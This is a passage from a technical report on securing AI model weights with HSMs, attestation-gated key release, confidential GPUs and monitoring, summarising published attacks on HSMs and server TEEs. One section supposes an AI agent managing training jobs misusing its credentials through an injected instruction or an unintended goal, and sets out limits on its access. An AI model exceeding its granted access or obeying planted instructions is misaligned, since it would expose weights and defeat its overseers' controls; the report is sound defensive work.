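Two approvals are a low minimum for a root key. With five custodians and the assumptions above, an attacker would control two of them with a probability of 2.3%, about 20 times the figure for three. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter recruitment by states. That is a good reason to choose a larger m for the root key and reserve dual authorization for lesser operations. The draft also quotes NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes it harder for the same two people to get used to approving each other's requests.

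### Mistakes and how they appear in an audit

| Mistake | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| One person uses several custodians' cards | A card was in use while its owner was on leave |
| A former employee is still a custodian | A name on the custodian list is missing from the payroll |
| A share has disappeared | Its holder has not shown it for more than a year |
| Nobody checks the seals | The number on the bag differs from the last record |
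| Staff fill in the script afterwards | The times are suspiciously regular or disagree with the video |
| Nobody has tested the backup | There is no record of a restore |
| One administrator can change the quorum | A trial on a spare module succeeds with one card |
| Old shares still work | Backups under the old recovery key still exist |
| A retired module still holds keys | The inventory shows its removal but no erasure |

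Custodians change more often than companies tend to expect. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records five replacements among the 14 crypto officers between November 2023 and November 2025. IANA also requires every holder of a recovery share to prove once a year that they still have it. If three of seven shares disappear, the remaining four can't rebuild the recovery key. A working HSM that contains the key can still issue a new set, but the company has to notice the loss before it needs the shares.

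If a company issues new shares of the same recovery key, the old shares can still be used to reconstruct it. To shut out former custodians, the company has to create a new recovery key, make new backups encrypted with it and destroy the old backups.

Retiring a module also requires a ceremony. IANA's staff erase the module, check that it has reset, and may then destroy it, as they did with two old HSMs at *Root KSK Ceremony 62* in August 2026.

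IANA records every departure from the script as an incident. Cards sometimes fail and safes sometimes jam, so an auditor who finds years of scripts with no recorded exceptions should compare a few of them with the video.

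## Releasing keys only to machines that prove their state

Custodians can't approve each request for a data key individually, so they approve a set of conditions in advance, and each machine must prove it meets them. The proof is an attestation report, in which the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software it has started.

An ordinary password or certificate proves less than an attestation report, because an intruder who takes over a host can use it too. In that case, the report should show that the host has started something the company never approved.

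### Recording what a machine has started

A computer starts in stages: firmware loads an operating system, which loads other programs. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a register in protected hardware. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

If the register starts at 0, it holds hash(0, F) after firmware F is measured and hash(hash(0, F), O) after operating system O is measured. Altered firmware changes the first value and therefore every later one. The altered firmware can report false measurements for later stages, but to hide its own presence it would need to find an input that returns the register to the expected value. With a 256-bit hash, that takes about 2^256 attempts.

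No earlier stage measures the first one, so chip makers put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

The register covers only what the machine loads at the start. If an intruder later exploits a bug in an approved program, the values stay the same and the machine still passes. The program that receives the keys should therefore be as small as possible.

### From the HSM to the accelerator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a design for running trained models on machines that the model's owner doesn't trust. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). With NVIDIA's accelerators, the TEE is a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts so that the rest of the server, including the administrator's software, can't read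 it.

With the GPU's own report added, a release works like this:

1. A small program called a loader starts inside the confidential virtual machine and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The loader creates a new key pair. The processor signs a report that contains the boot measurements and the public key.
3. The loader collects a signed report from each GPU.
4. It sends the reports and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection.
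5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the reports with the release policy, which is the list of conditions that the custodians approved.
6. The HSM unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the public key from the processor's report.
7. The loader decrypts the data key and then the weights, and sends the weights to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

The signed report has to include the TEE's public key. Otherwise, an intruder on the host could forward a genuine report with their own public key and receive the data key. An intruder who copies the whole exchange cannot decrypt the data key, because the private key never leaves the TEE.

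Step 5 needs as much protection as step 6. If the comparison runs on an ordinary server, anyone who controls that server can approve any machine. Some cloud key services have the check built in. Microsoft Azure offers it as Secure Key Release, and AWS's key service can check reports from AWS's own TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it a challenging engineering task for a company to write its own check, and one mistake in validating a signature could let a malicious program pass.

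The key service also needs the manufacturers' certificates, the expected firmware measurements and lists of revoked keys. NVIDIA runs online services for all three. According to Intel, a customer would normally need separate services for the processor and the GPU, but Intel and NVIDIA offer a joint one for Intel processors with H100 GPUs. A cluster that relies on an online service can't restart while the service is down, and a network with no outside connections can't use one. NVIDIA supplies a verification program that runs locally, but staff then have to bring in new revocation lists regularly. If they do this weekly, the cluster may accept a revoked key for up to seven days.

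### Writing the release policy

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Measurements match an approved loader | An intruder starts other software and requests the key |
| Debug mode is off | Someone reads the TEE's memory with a debugger |
| Firmware is at or above a minimum version | A machine runs old firmware with a known flaw |
| The GPU is in confidential mode | Weights cross the server's internal links unencrypted |
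| The processor and GPUs are on the company's list | Someone else's genuine machine gets the key |
| The data key belongs to a file assigned to this host | One hijacked host collects the keys of the others |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets and works with many models. Developers can then release a new model without changing the loader, so the approved measurements rarely change and a quorum can realistically approve each change.

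The custodians still have to know that the hash they approve comes from reviewed source code. With a reproducible build, the same source always produces an identical program, so two teams can build it separately and compare the hashes. The comparison reveals tampering with one team's build server. It doesn't help if both teams use the same compromised tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers had used an unencrypted connection to download their tools for building Intel TEE programs, so an attacker could have replaced the tools.

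An outdated approval can expose a key just as a bad new one can. If a loader has a flaw and its hash stays in the policy, an attacker can start that version, exploit the flaw and collect the key. During an update, the policy has to accept both the old and new versions for a while, so operators should set a date for removing the old one.

Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker takes over the administrator account of a company that keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service at AWS, then gains access to the key by making a small change to the policy. The HSM itself should therefore enforce the quorum for policy changes.

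### The root of trust inside the chip

An attestation report is only as reliable as the key that signs it. The root of trust is the part of a chip that holds this key, or the secret it is derived from, and runs the first code at boot, which cannot be changed. Most roots of trust are proprietary.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data center chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra* lists its parts as the circuit design of a small processor, dedicated circuits for cryptography, and firmware. A manufacturer can build Caliptra into a processor, a GPU or a storage drive.

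Each chip contains its own random secret, from which it calculates an identity key pair. The manufacturer's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key. When the chip starts, Caliptra checks the firmware's signature and measures the firmware. A customer can follow the signatures from the report to the chip's certificate and to the manufacturer.

At the manufacturer's end of this chain, HSMs hold the certificate authority's private keys and the keys that sign firmware. A thief with the certificate authority's key could issue certificates for chips that don't exist, and the data center could catch them only by checking against a list of known chips. Thales sells HSMs for this purpose, so its brief stresses them.

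Caliptra can require two signatures on firmware, one with the usual elliptic-curve method and one with LMS, which should withstand quantum computers. An LMS key consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring an HSM from a backup is risky because it may reuse one-time keys that the original had already used. The Caliptra project recommends creating the LMS keys in several HSMs at different locations. If each HSM has its own one-time keys, the others can keep signing after one fails, and no one has to restore a backup. From version 2.0, manufacturers can instead use ML-DSA, which has no one-time keys to track.

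The open design lets outsiders look for mistakes in the logic. It does not protect data in the server's main memory, which is outside the chip.

### What NVIDIA's systems protect

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it agrees on a shared secret with NVIDIA's driver in the confidential virtual machine. All the keys for traffic between the two come from this secret.

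The GPU's protection depends on a TEE on the server's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, because the driver there configures the GPU and handles the weights before they reach it. Anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection too. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the newer Blackwell GPUs also depend on the processor's TEE for memory isolation and code checks.

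| Where the weights are | H100 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted by the processor's TEE | Encrypted by the processor's TEE |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs in a server | Unencrypted in the mode for several GPUs | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable, behind access control | Sources disagree |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other GPUs. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*) confirms that someone with physical access could intercept the traffic on those links, but adds that a device able to decode it may be hard to get.

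The B200's memory matters more, since the weights stay there for as long as the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell introduces memory encryption, but its researchers had no access to a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are still in plaintext and that encrypting them would slow every memory access too much. A buyer should assume the weights are in plaintext until NVIDIA confirms in writing that they are encrypted.

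Confidential mode slows training more than it slows well-configured model serving. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with and without it. Confidential mode reduced serving throughput by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings. It reduced training throughput on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%, entirely because it encrypts the traffic between them. In the example cluster of 80,000 accelerators, that would be equivalent to leaving 8,000 to 10,400 of them idle, or losing up to $20,800 an hour at $2 per accelerator. The training loss could be higher in such a cluster, because Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers.

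Loading is slower too. Encrypted data reaches each GPU at about 10 GB a second, so filling a B200's 183 GB of memory takes about 18 seconds.

These measurements don't test security. Gu and colleagues examined it, but much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so they had to infer what several parts do from patents and intercepted messages. They assume an attacker has physical access to the server, which is more than Intel and AMD promise to resist. They treat attacks that open the chip package to probe its memory as out of scope, and they expect most such attempts to destroy the chip.

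### Three attacks through the memory slots

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs of server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how these processors encrypt memory. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it but can recognize repeated values and draw conclusions from them. AES-GCM avoids such repeats with a fresh nonce, as described earlier for checkpoints. Intel's older TEE for personal computers also varied its encryption with every write, but it covered at most 512 MB. Intel gave up that variation on servers to protect up to 1 TB.

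| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA's GPUs depend on TDX and SEV-SNP, so TEE.fail, which attacks them, matters most for an AI data center.

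KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, says that attackers could get the necessary access to the motherboard through data center maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace. WireTap's equipment came from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

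Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a dishonest administrator already has. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that the official check rated as fully up to date, and could then sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting the report of a GPU in a different computer as their own, while running GPU programs without a TEE.

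Intel and AMD both responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. In its reply to the first two attacks, Intel cited a 2021 paper in which it had said so. It recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode doesn't stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes.

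The manufacturers' position is consistent, and it is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center's operator and worries only about remote intruders. But many customers buy TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, and the attack the manufacturers exclude costs less than a laptop to carry out.

No later fix has closed the gap. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) still called it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

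Forging reports may not require physical access on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which these processors derive their attestation keys. Those keys depend on the firmware version, so an attacker with the secret can presumably calculate the key for any version, including one that fixes the flaw. Requiring the latest firmware in the release policy would therefore not help. The safest course is to exclude these processors from the policy.

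### A Level 4 HSM and a forged report

Suppose a release policy accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine that runs the approved loader. An attacker could buy such a machine, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to sign a report containing the approved measurements and their own public key. The report would pass every check, and the HSM would encrypt the data key to the attacker's public key.

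The attacker also needs a connection to the key service and a copy of the encrypted weights, but never has to go near the data center. Nobody touches the HSM, so its tamper sensors don't trigger, and its log shows an ordinary release. Level 4 doesn't help against this attack, because a key that leaves the HSM is only as physically secure as the weakest machine allowed to receive it.

The wrapping key and the root key stay inside the HSM, so the loss depends on how much data that one data key can decrypt. Chuang and colleagues describe the opposite arrangement in Secret, a blockchain network whose validating machines all shared one master key inside their TEEs. The researchers extracted a single machine's secret, used it to obtain the master key and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

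The same weakness affects RAND's advice to generate and store the weight encryption keys inside the TEE at SL4 and SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively means running the key service there too. RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, which current server processors don't do. Until they do, long-lived keys are safer in an HSM, even a Level 3 one.

### Known machines in known racks

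The most useful countermeasure is to release keys only to machines that the company has listed. Chuang and colleagues suggest this, and Intel says platform owners can use the certificates their machines present to show which ones are theirs. An attestation key stolen from a machine bought elsewhere is then useless, so an attacker has to get at one of the listed machines.

When staff install a server, they add the identities of its processors and GPUs to a list and record which of them belong together. Without a record of which belong together, a GPU report from another server would pass. With two processors and eight GPUs in each of 10,000 hosts, the list has 100,000 entries, or 3.2 MB at 32 bytes each. The custodians only need to sign its hash.

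Keeping the list current takes more work. At the failure rate assumed earlier, between five and six hosts fail every day. If each failed host had to be replaced with a newly approved one, the custodians would have to meet daily. They could instead approve a month's supply of spares at once, about 165 servers, which staff would keep locked up and switched off until needed.

A company that rents machines from a provider can't compile the list itself. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organization responsible for a machine endorse it, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data center. Both require trusting the provider, not just the chip. That may be acceptable if the provider is a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but much less so if it is a small reseller.

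A technician can still attack a listed machine, so the key service should also check where a request comes from. If the service accepts a host's requests only from that host's port on the rack's network switch, a key copied from the machine doesn't work from any other port.

Fitting an interposer normally requires switching off the server and removing a memory module. The key service can therefore suspend any host that goes offline unexpectedly until two people have looked inside it. This is feasible with five or six failures a day, but it wouldn't catch an interposer fitted before delivery.

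### Smaller keys, fewer releases and a guarded room

Limiting what each key opens works well for training, where one forged report yields only the key to one host's shard. It works badly for serving a finished model, because a single server can hold the whole model. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB of the server's 1.46 TB of GPU memory. Every such server has to receive the keys to the whole model, so one forged report yields all of them. The company can only reduce the number of servers and sites that receive these keys.

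Short lifetimes offer limited protection, because refusing new requests doesn't take back keys already released. Limiting when keys can be released is more useful. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when somebody needs to load the weights. This suits archived models, but not a training run that may have to restart at any hour. During training, the key service can at least compare key requests with restarts, and it should raise an alert immediately if a host requests its key twice without restarting in between.

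Thiergart and colleagues also call for repeated attestation while the accelerators are working, with logs that reveal any tampering. This can expose a host that has restarted with different software, but not one whose attestation key an attacker has stolen.

None of these checks can detect an interposer, but the guarded room protects against one because someone has to open the server to fit it. The precautions described earlier for the HSM, above all the rule that nobody is ever alone with it, therefore have to cover every host on the list, as well as deliveries and repairs. Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, for instance with X-rays. They also recommend testing a sample of new accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

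## How keys are misused or stolen despite the module

An attacker can use or steal the keys in an HSM without opening it. Some commands may expose a key, the firmware may have a flaw, or the attacker may control a machine that the HSM trusts. A key that also exists outside an HSM can be stolen from there. Each of these failures has a well-known example. Researchers attacked the IBM 4758 and a Gemalto card to test them, while intruders attacked DigiNotar and Microsoft.

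### Commands that expose a key: the IBM 4758

An HSM accepts a fixed list of commands from other programs. A sequence of these commands can reveal a key even if each one is harmless alone. The Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), free banking software that came with the IBM 4758, had this weakness, although the module's Level 4 enclosure has no published break. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond exploited the weakness in a simulated bank in 2001.

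Banks used the bit-by-bit splitting described earlier for the top key they shared with another bank. Three security officers each entered one part, A, B or C, and the HSM combined them into K = A ⊕ B ⊕ C. Any one officer could change the result. For example, the officer holding C could enter C ⊕ d instead, which would turn the key into K ⊕ d. That officer would know the difference between the two keys, d, but not either key.

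A dishonest officer who repeats this with 16,384 values of d gets 16,384 related keys, and finding any one of them reveals the rest. The keys were for DES, which has 2^56 possible keys. The researchers' $995 circuit board tested 33 million keys a second. It would have needed about 35 years on average to find one particular key, but it had an even chance of finding one of the 16,384 within 25 hours.

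The bank's most valuable keys used Triple DES, which is far too strong for such a search. Triple DES encrypts with one half of the key, decrypts with the other half and encrypts with the first half again. If the halves are identical, two of the three steps cancel out, leaving ordinary DES. The CCA didn't bind the two halves of a key together, so Clayton and Bond could start with a weak key, convert it into one the CCA accepted as strong, and use that to export the bank's keys.

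*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes an attack that required 10 minutes of access to the HSM, with the searching done elsewhere. In two trials, the searches took 27 and 32 hours in total. According to the paper, perhaps three or four people in a bank would have had the necessary permissions, and any of them could have acted alone.

IBM answered that the attack would be infeasible in a realistic installation, because a bank shouldn't let an insider run arbitrary programs and carry the results away. The advice is sound, but the split key was supposed to protect the bank even from a dishonest officer. IBM also said the attack didn't affect the card's validation, and the researchers agreed. Laboratories had validated the hardware and firmware at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3, but never the CCA.

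In February 2002, IBM released a version in which the person who checks a finished key can't alter it. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* notes that the new version also had settings to switch the fixes off, so an auditor had to check the settings as well as the version number. Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, wrote on a security mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

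While studying the attack, IBM found that the CCA's behavior also didn't match one of its written rules about exporting keys. This flaw made part of the researchers' work unnecessary. The formal proof described earlier can't rule out this kind of mistake.

Bédrune and Campana (2019), in *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!*, describe a weakness found in SafeNet's Luna HSMs in 2015. A logged-in user could make short keys out of pieces of a long one and then guess each piece separately. A 256-bit key has 16 pieces of 16 bits, each with 65,536 possible values, so the whole key takes about a million guesses instead of 2^256. Longer keys therefore don't solve the problem. A researcher had described the same attack 12 years earlier. In response to the 2015 finding, SafeNet changed its default configuration to disable the commands used to make the short keys.

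Both attacks leave obvious traces. Thousands of new keys appear within minutes on a device that normally receives a few at a key ceremony, and some have odd attributes, such as identical halves or a length of 16 bits. Clayton and Bond warn that banks audited these commands poorly. The data leaving an HSM is encrypted, so the programmers who design the audit may not realize that the data matters.

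The best control is to disable every command that the cluster doesn't need. PKCS #11, the usual standard for HSM commands, has about 70 functions, and the card that Bédrune and Campana tested offered 250 cryptographic methods through them, according to the slides for their talk (2019). A training cluster needs perhaps a dozen of these to create, wrap and unwrap data keys and to sign files.

### A flaw in the firmware: the Gemalto card

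Bédrune and Campana work for the Donjon, the security team of Ledger, a French cryptocurrency company. They examined a plug-in HSM validated at Level 3 under FIPS 140-2. The card erases the key that encrypts its stored secrets if its sensors detect that someone has moved or opened it. The paper doesn't name the manufacturer, but CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) reports that Gemalto confirmed the HSM was its SafeNet ProtectServer.

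The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the host server but has no password for the HSM. They wrote a program that sent the HSM slightly corrupted requests, using only functions that need no login. The program found about 14 errors in how the HSM handled memory, according to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), an English summary of the work. One of these errors let the researchers run their own code inside the HSM.

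The rest of the attack was easier because the card used a Linux kernel from 2009, ran every program with full privileges and had none of the usual defenses against memory errors. The researchers changed the login check to accept any password, logged in as administrator and copied the card's storage along with the key that encrypted it. That key protected every user's secrets, whatever their passwords. The card's sensors did not detect the attack because it involved no physical tampering.

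The researchers found another flaw in the update process. The card checked that new firmware had a valid signature but not that the signature was the manufacturer's, so an administrator could install altered firmware. They added a back door that survived later updates and made the card's random numbers predictable. In a training cluster, that could be worse than the theft of existing keys, because the attacker could work out every new data key the HSM generated, even after the company had installed the official fix.

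Ledger's *A Note on Recent Research on HSM Security* (2019) says that the team reported the flaws in the summer of 2018 and that the manufacturer patched them a few months later, before publication. Bédrune and Campana tested the new firmware in advance and praise the manufacturer's cooperation. They also note that the card still accepted older firmware, so an attacker with administrator access could return it to a vulnerable version and attack it again.

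Entrust, a competitor, promptly said its own HSMs weren't vulnerable. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, says the modules reject older firmware with reported flaws and run customers' code in isolation. This is a seller's description of its own product, but buyers can ask every manufacturer about both points.

Level 4 would probably not have changed the outcome, although its extra design documentation might have exposed the mistake in the update process.

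An attacker who is still looking for a flaw may cause unexplained crashes and restarts. But a careful attacker will practice on another card, which an organized group can afford at the 2017 prices of $9,500 to $29,500 listed in the slides. Later signs are an unplanned administrator login, a new software module and missing log entries. The Gemalto card kept its logs in memory that the researchers controlled, which is another reason to copy logs to a separate machine.

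Installing patches promptly is the first defense. Another is a filter that passes only the requests the cluster uses. Bédrune and Campana built one into the card and expected it to block most of the flaws they had found, although some functions had to remain unfiltered. *Caml Crush*, by Calderon, Benadjila and Daubignard, describes a filter that runs between the clients and the HSM. In the example cluster, it could run on the key servers. An intruder who controls a key server can bypass the filter, so those servers should do nothing else. If an operator suspects that someone has altered an HSM's firmware, replacing the module is safer than updating it.

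### Using the key without stealing it: DigiNotar

Web browsers relied on signatures from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to check that websites were genuine. In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to create false certificates for hundreds of websites, including Google and Skype. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, somebody used the false certificates for almost two months to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting every certificate DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt.

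DigiNotar kept its private keys in a network HSM. The security company Fox-IT investigated the attack and reported to the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). An attacker who controlled the certificate servers still could not issue a certificate unless an operator had activated the key with a smart card. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes Fox-IT's finding that DigiNotar had no records of whether or when staff had used the cards. The one exception was a card for retail payment certificates, which had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

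The keys behind the false certificates must therefore have been active during the intrusion. Staff had presumably left them active so that the servers could work without interruption, but the missing records make this impossible to confirm. The HSM then signed what the servers sent. The private keys may never have left the device, but that did not protect the people in Iran.

Level 4 would not have helped, because its two-factor login protects only activation, and the intruder needed a key that somebody had already activated.

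The clearest sign of the attack would have been signatures without matching orders. If customers order 50 certificates in a day and the HSM counts 180 signatures, 130 are unexplained. The two figures have to come from systems with different administrators, because an intruder on the certificate server can also forge orders. The missing smart-card records were another warning, which an auditor could have noticed before the attack.

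Operators can limit misuse by making each activation expire. For example, they can activate a firmware signing key for one signature at a ceremony and then return the cards to the safe. The checkpoint key has to stay active, but the HSM or the key service can limit it to the expected 24 signatures a day plus a few for retries.

### A stolen key that still worked: Storm-0558

In 2023, Storm-0558, a group associated with China, read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* lists the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China among the victims. The group used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge tokens, which are small signed files that identify a logged-in user to a mail server.

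The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the US government's main account of the attack. The signing key used in the intrusion was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's systems also accepted its signatures for business accounts. The Board found that this gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account", as quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). Microsoft had also failed to rotate its signing keys, which left a seven-year-old key active, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*.

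Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. The Board objected that Microsoft had only theorized this was technically possible. Microsoft corrected its statement in March 2024, as ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports.

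It is therefore uncertain what an HSM would have prevented. If the key did come from a crash dump, an HSM would have stopped the theft by keeping the key out of the server's memory. A Level 3 module would have done this as effectively as a Level 4 one, since the published accounts don't mention a physical attack. Retiring the 2016 key after two years would have made it useless by 2019, however the group obtained it, though the group might then have tried to steal a newer one.

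A thief can sign with a stolen key on another machine, so the forgeries don't appear in the owner's signing log. They can be detected only where somebody uses them. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed suspicious email activity on June 15, 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. BTW Media attributes the discovery to enhanced logs of mailbox access.

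AI developers can look for the same sign by having each accelerator report the hash of the firmware it has accepted and comparing these hashes with the HSM's signing log. If a file has a valid signature but the HSM never signed it, someone else has the key. Machines should also accept each key for only one purpose, so that a checkpoint key can't approve firmware, and should stop accepting the key after a fixed date.

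### A valid request for a checkpoint

The DigiNotar case is the closest match for a training cluster, where the HSM must handle thousands of requests without human approval. Suppose an administrator who is allowed to start jobs on the example cluster of 10,000 hosts starts an approved job that loads last night's checkpoint, then has it write the decrypted weights to storage the administrator controls. The machines are genuine, the loader is approved and the files belong to the right hosts, so the HSM unwraps the data keys and its log shows an ordinary restart.

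Neither attestation nor a Level 4 enclosure prevents this. Attestation proves which software started, not why someone started it. The key service must also require each request to name a job that another team has approved, including where its output may go. The administrator then needs an accomplice. The approved job still holds readable weights, so limits on outgoing network traffic have to provide the rest of the protection.

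An AI agent that manages training jobs needs similar credentials and can misuse them in similar ways, whether through a mistake, an instruction hidden in a file it reads, or a goal its developers didn't intend. The HSM can't distinguish these cases from normal work. Some of the usual warning signs for engineers, such as a request at three in the morning, are also weaker because agents normally work at all hours.

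Operators can still limit the damage:

- Give each agent its own identity. If it borrows an engineer's login, the log can't show which of them made a request.
- Issue credentials that expire within hours and work for one training run only.
- Keep policy changes, key exports and access to archived models out of the agent's reach.
- Don't count an agent as one of the people who must approve a privileged operation. If it acts for another approver, it adds no second judgment.

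These limits also apply to ordinary scripts, which often run for years with a password that nobody has changed.

### Alarms that people will still read

Alarms based only on request rates would work badly here. After a restart, 10,000 requests in ten seconds are normal. A patient insider who can reassign shards to a host could request 100 data keys a day and have the keys to the whole checkpoint in 100 days without causing a spike. Counting the different shards each identity has requested keys for would work better. A host normally needs one, plus a few if it replaces failed machines, so a host that has requested keys for 20 deserves attention however slowly it made the requests.

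A single server legitimately receives all the keys for a finished model, so to detect misuse the operator has to compare the number of times servers load the model with the number of planned starts.

Too many false alarms would make the system useless. The cluster creates 240,000 data keys a day, so a rule that wrongly flags one request in 1,000 produces 240 false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. If the rule wrongly flags one in a million, staff get about one false alarm every four days and can investigate each one.

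Comparing independent records produces fewer false alarms than guessing what looks unusual. If each full restart unwraps 10,000 keys and the job scheduler lists five in a day, the HSM should have counted 50,000 unwraps. If it counted 50,412, staff have to explain the extra 412. Retries may account for most of them, so the key service should give each retry the same request number as the original.

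An even cheaper option is a decoy, a fake checkpoint that the company stores with a wrapped data key like any other. No job ever loads it, so almost any request for its key comes from someone exploring where they shouldn't. A decoy doesn't catch an insider who already knows which checkpoint to take.

Logs need protection because an intruder will try to delete entries. If the HSM numbers its entries and sends them to a machine with different administrators, a gap in the numbers reveals a deletion. A harmless test request every few minutes shows whether logging still works, since a period without entries could otherwise mean either that the HSM received no requests or that logging was disabled.

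The response also has to be fast, because 2 TB of weights can leave over a 10-gigabit line in about 27 minutes. A daily review would find the theft long after it was complete. For the most reliable alarms, such as a request for the decoy, the key service should suspend the requesting identity automatically. A mistaken suspension delays only one administrator or host. Staff should also cut the machine's network connection, because suspension doesn't remove data keys the machine already holds.

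### Monitoring checklist

The thresholds depend on the cluster, and operators should measure a few weeks of normal use before setting them.

| Sign | Compare with | How often | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New long-lived keys outside a ceremony | Ceremony scripts | Continuously | Suspend the login that created them |
| Keys that allow export, serve two purposes or have an unusual length | Approved list of attributes | Daily | Disable the key and find out what it has wrapped |
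| Administrator login at an unplanned time | Maintenance calendar | Continuously | Call the card's owner and suspend the login |
| HSM restarts or rejects many malformed requests | Maintenance records | Continuously | Disconnect the client that sent them |
| Changed firmware, modules or settings | Versions approved by the quorum | Daily | Take the HSM out of service |
| More signatures than approved files | Release and checkpoint records | Hourly | Suspend the signing key |
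| Signed files missing from the HSM's log | Hashes reported by the machines | Daily | Make every machine reject the old public key |
| One identity requests many different shards | Shard assignments | Continuously | Suspend the identity |
| Data keys released without an approved job | Job scheduler | Within minutes | Suspend the identity and cut its network connection |
| Any request for the decoy | Nothing; no job uses it | Continuously | Suspend the identity automatically |
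| Missing log numbers or test requests | Copy on a separate machine | Within minutes | Treat the HSM and its host as suspect |
| Keys still active after their retirement date | Key inventory | Monthly | Retire them and check that machines reject them |
| No alarm during a planned drill | Drill schedule | Quarterly | Repair the alarm and search the older logs |

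## Putting AI accelerators inside a tamper-responding enclosure

Accelerators hold readable weights no matter how well the operator guards the keys. A tamper-responding enclosure around the accelerators could protect those weights. An attacker would have to get through its mesh before attaching an interposer or a probe, and by then the enclosure should have erased both the weights and the keys.

No tamper-responding enclosure for AI accelerators appears to be on sale. The nearest product is the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines, the enclosed server mentioned earlier.

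### A small server in a Level 4 enclosure

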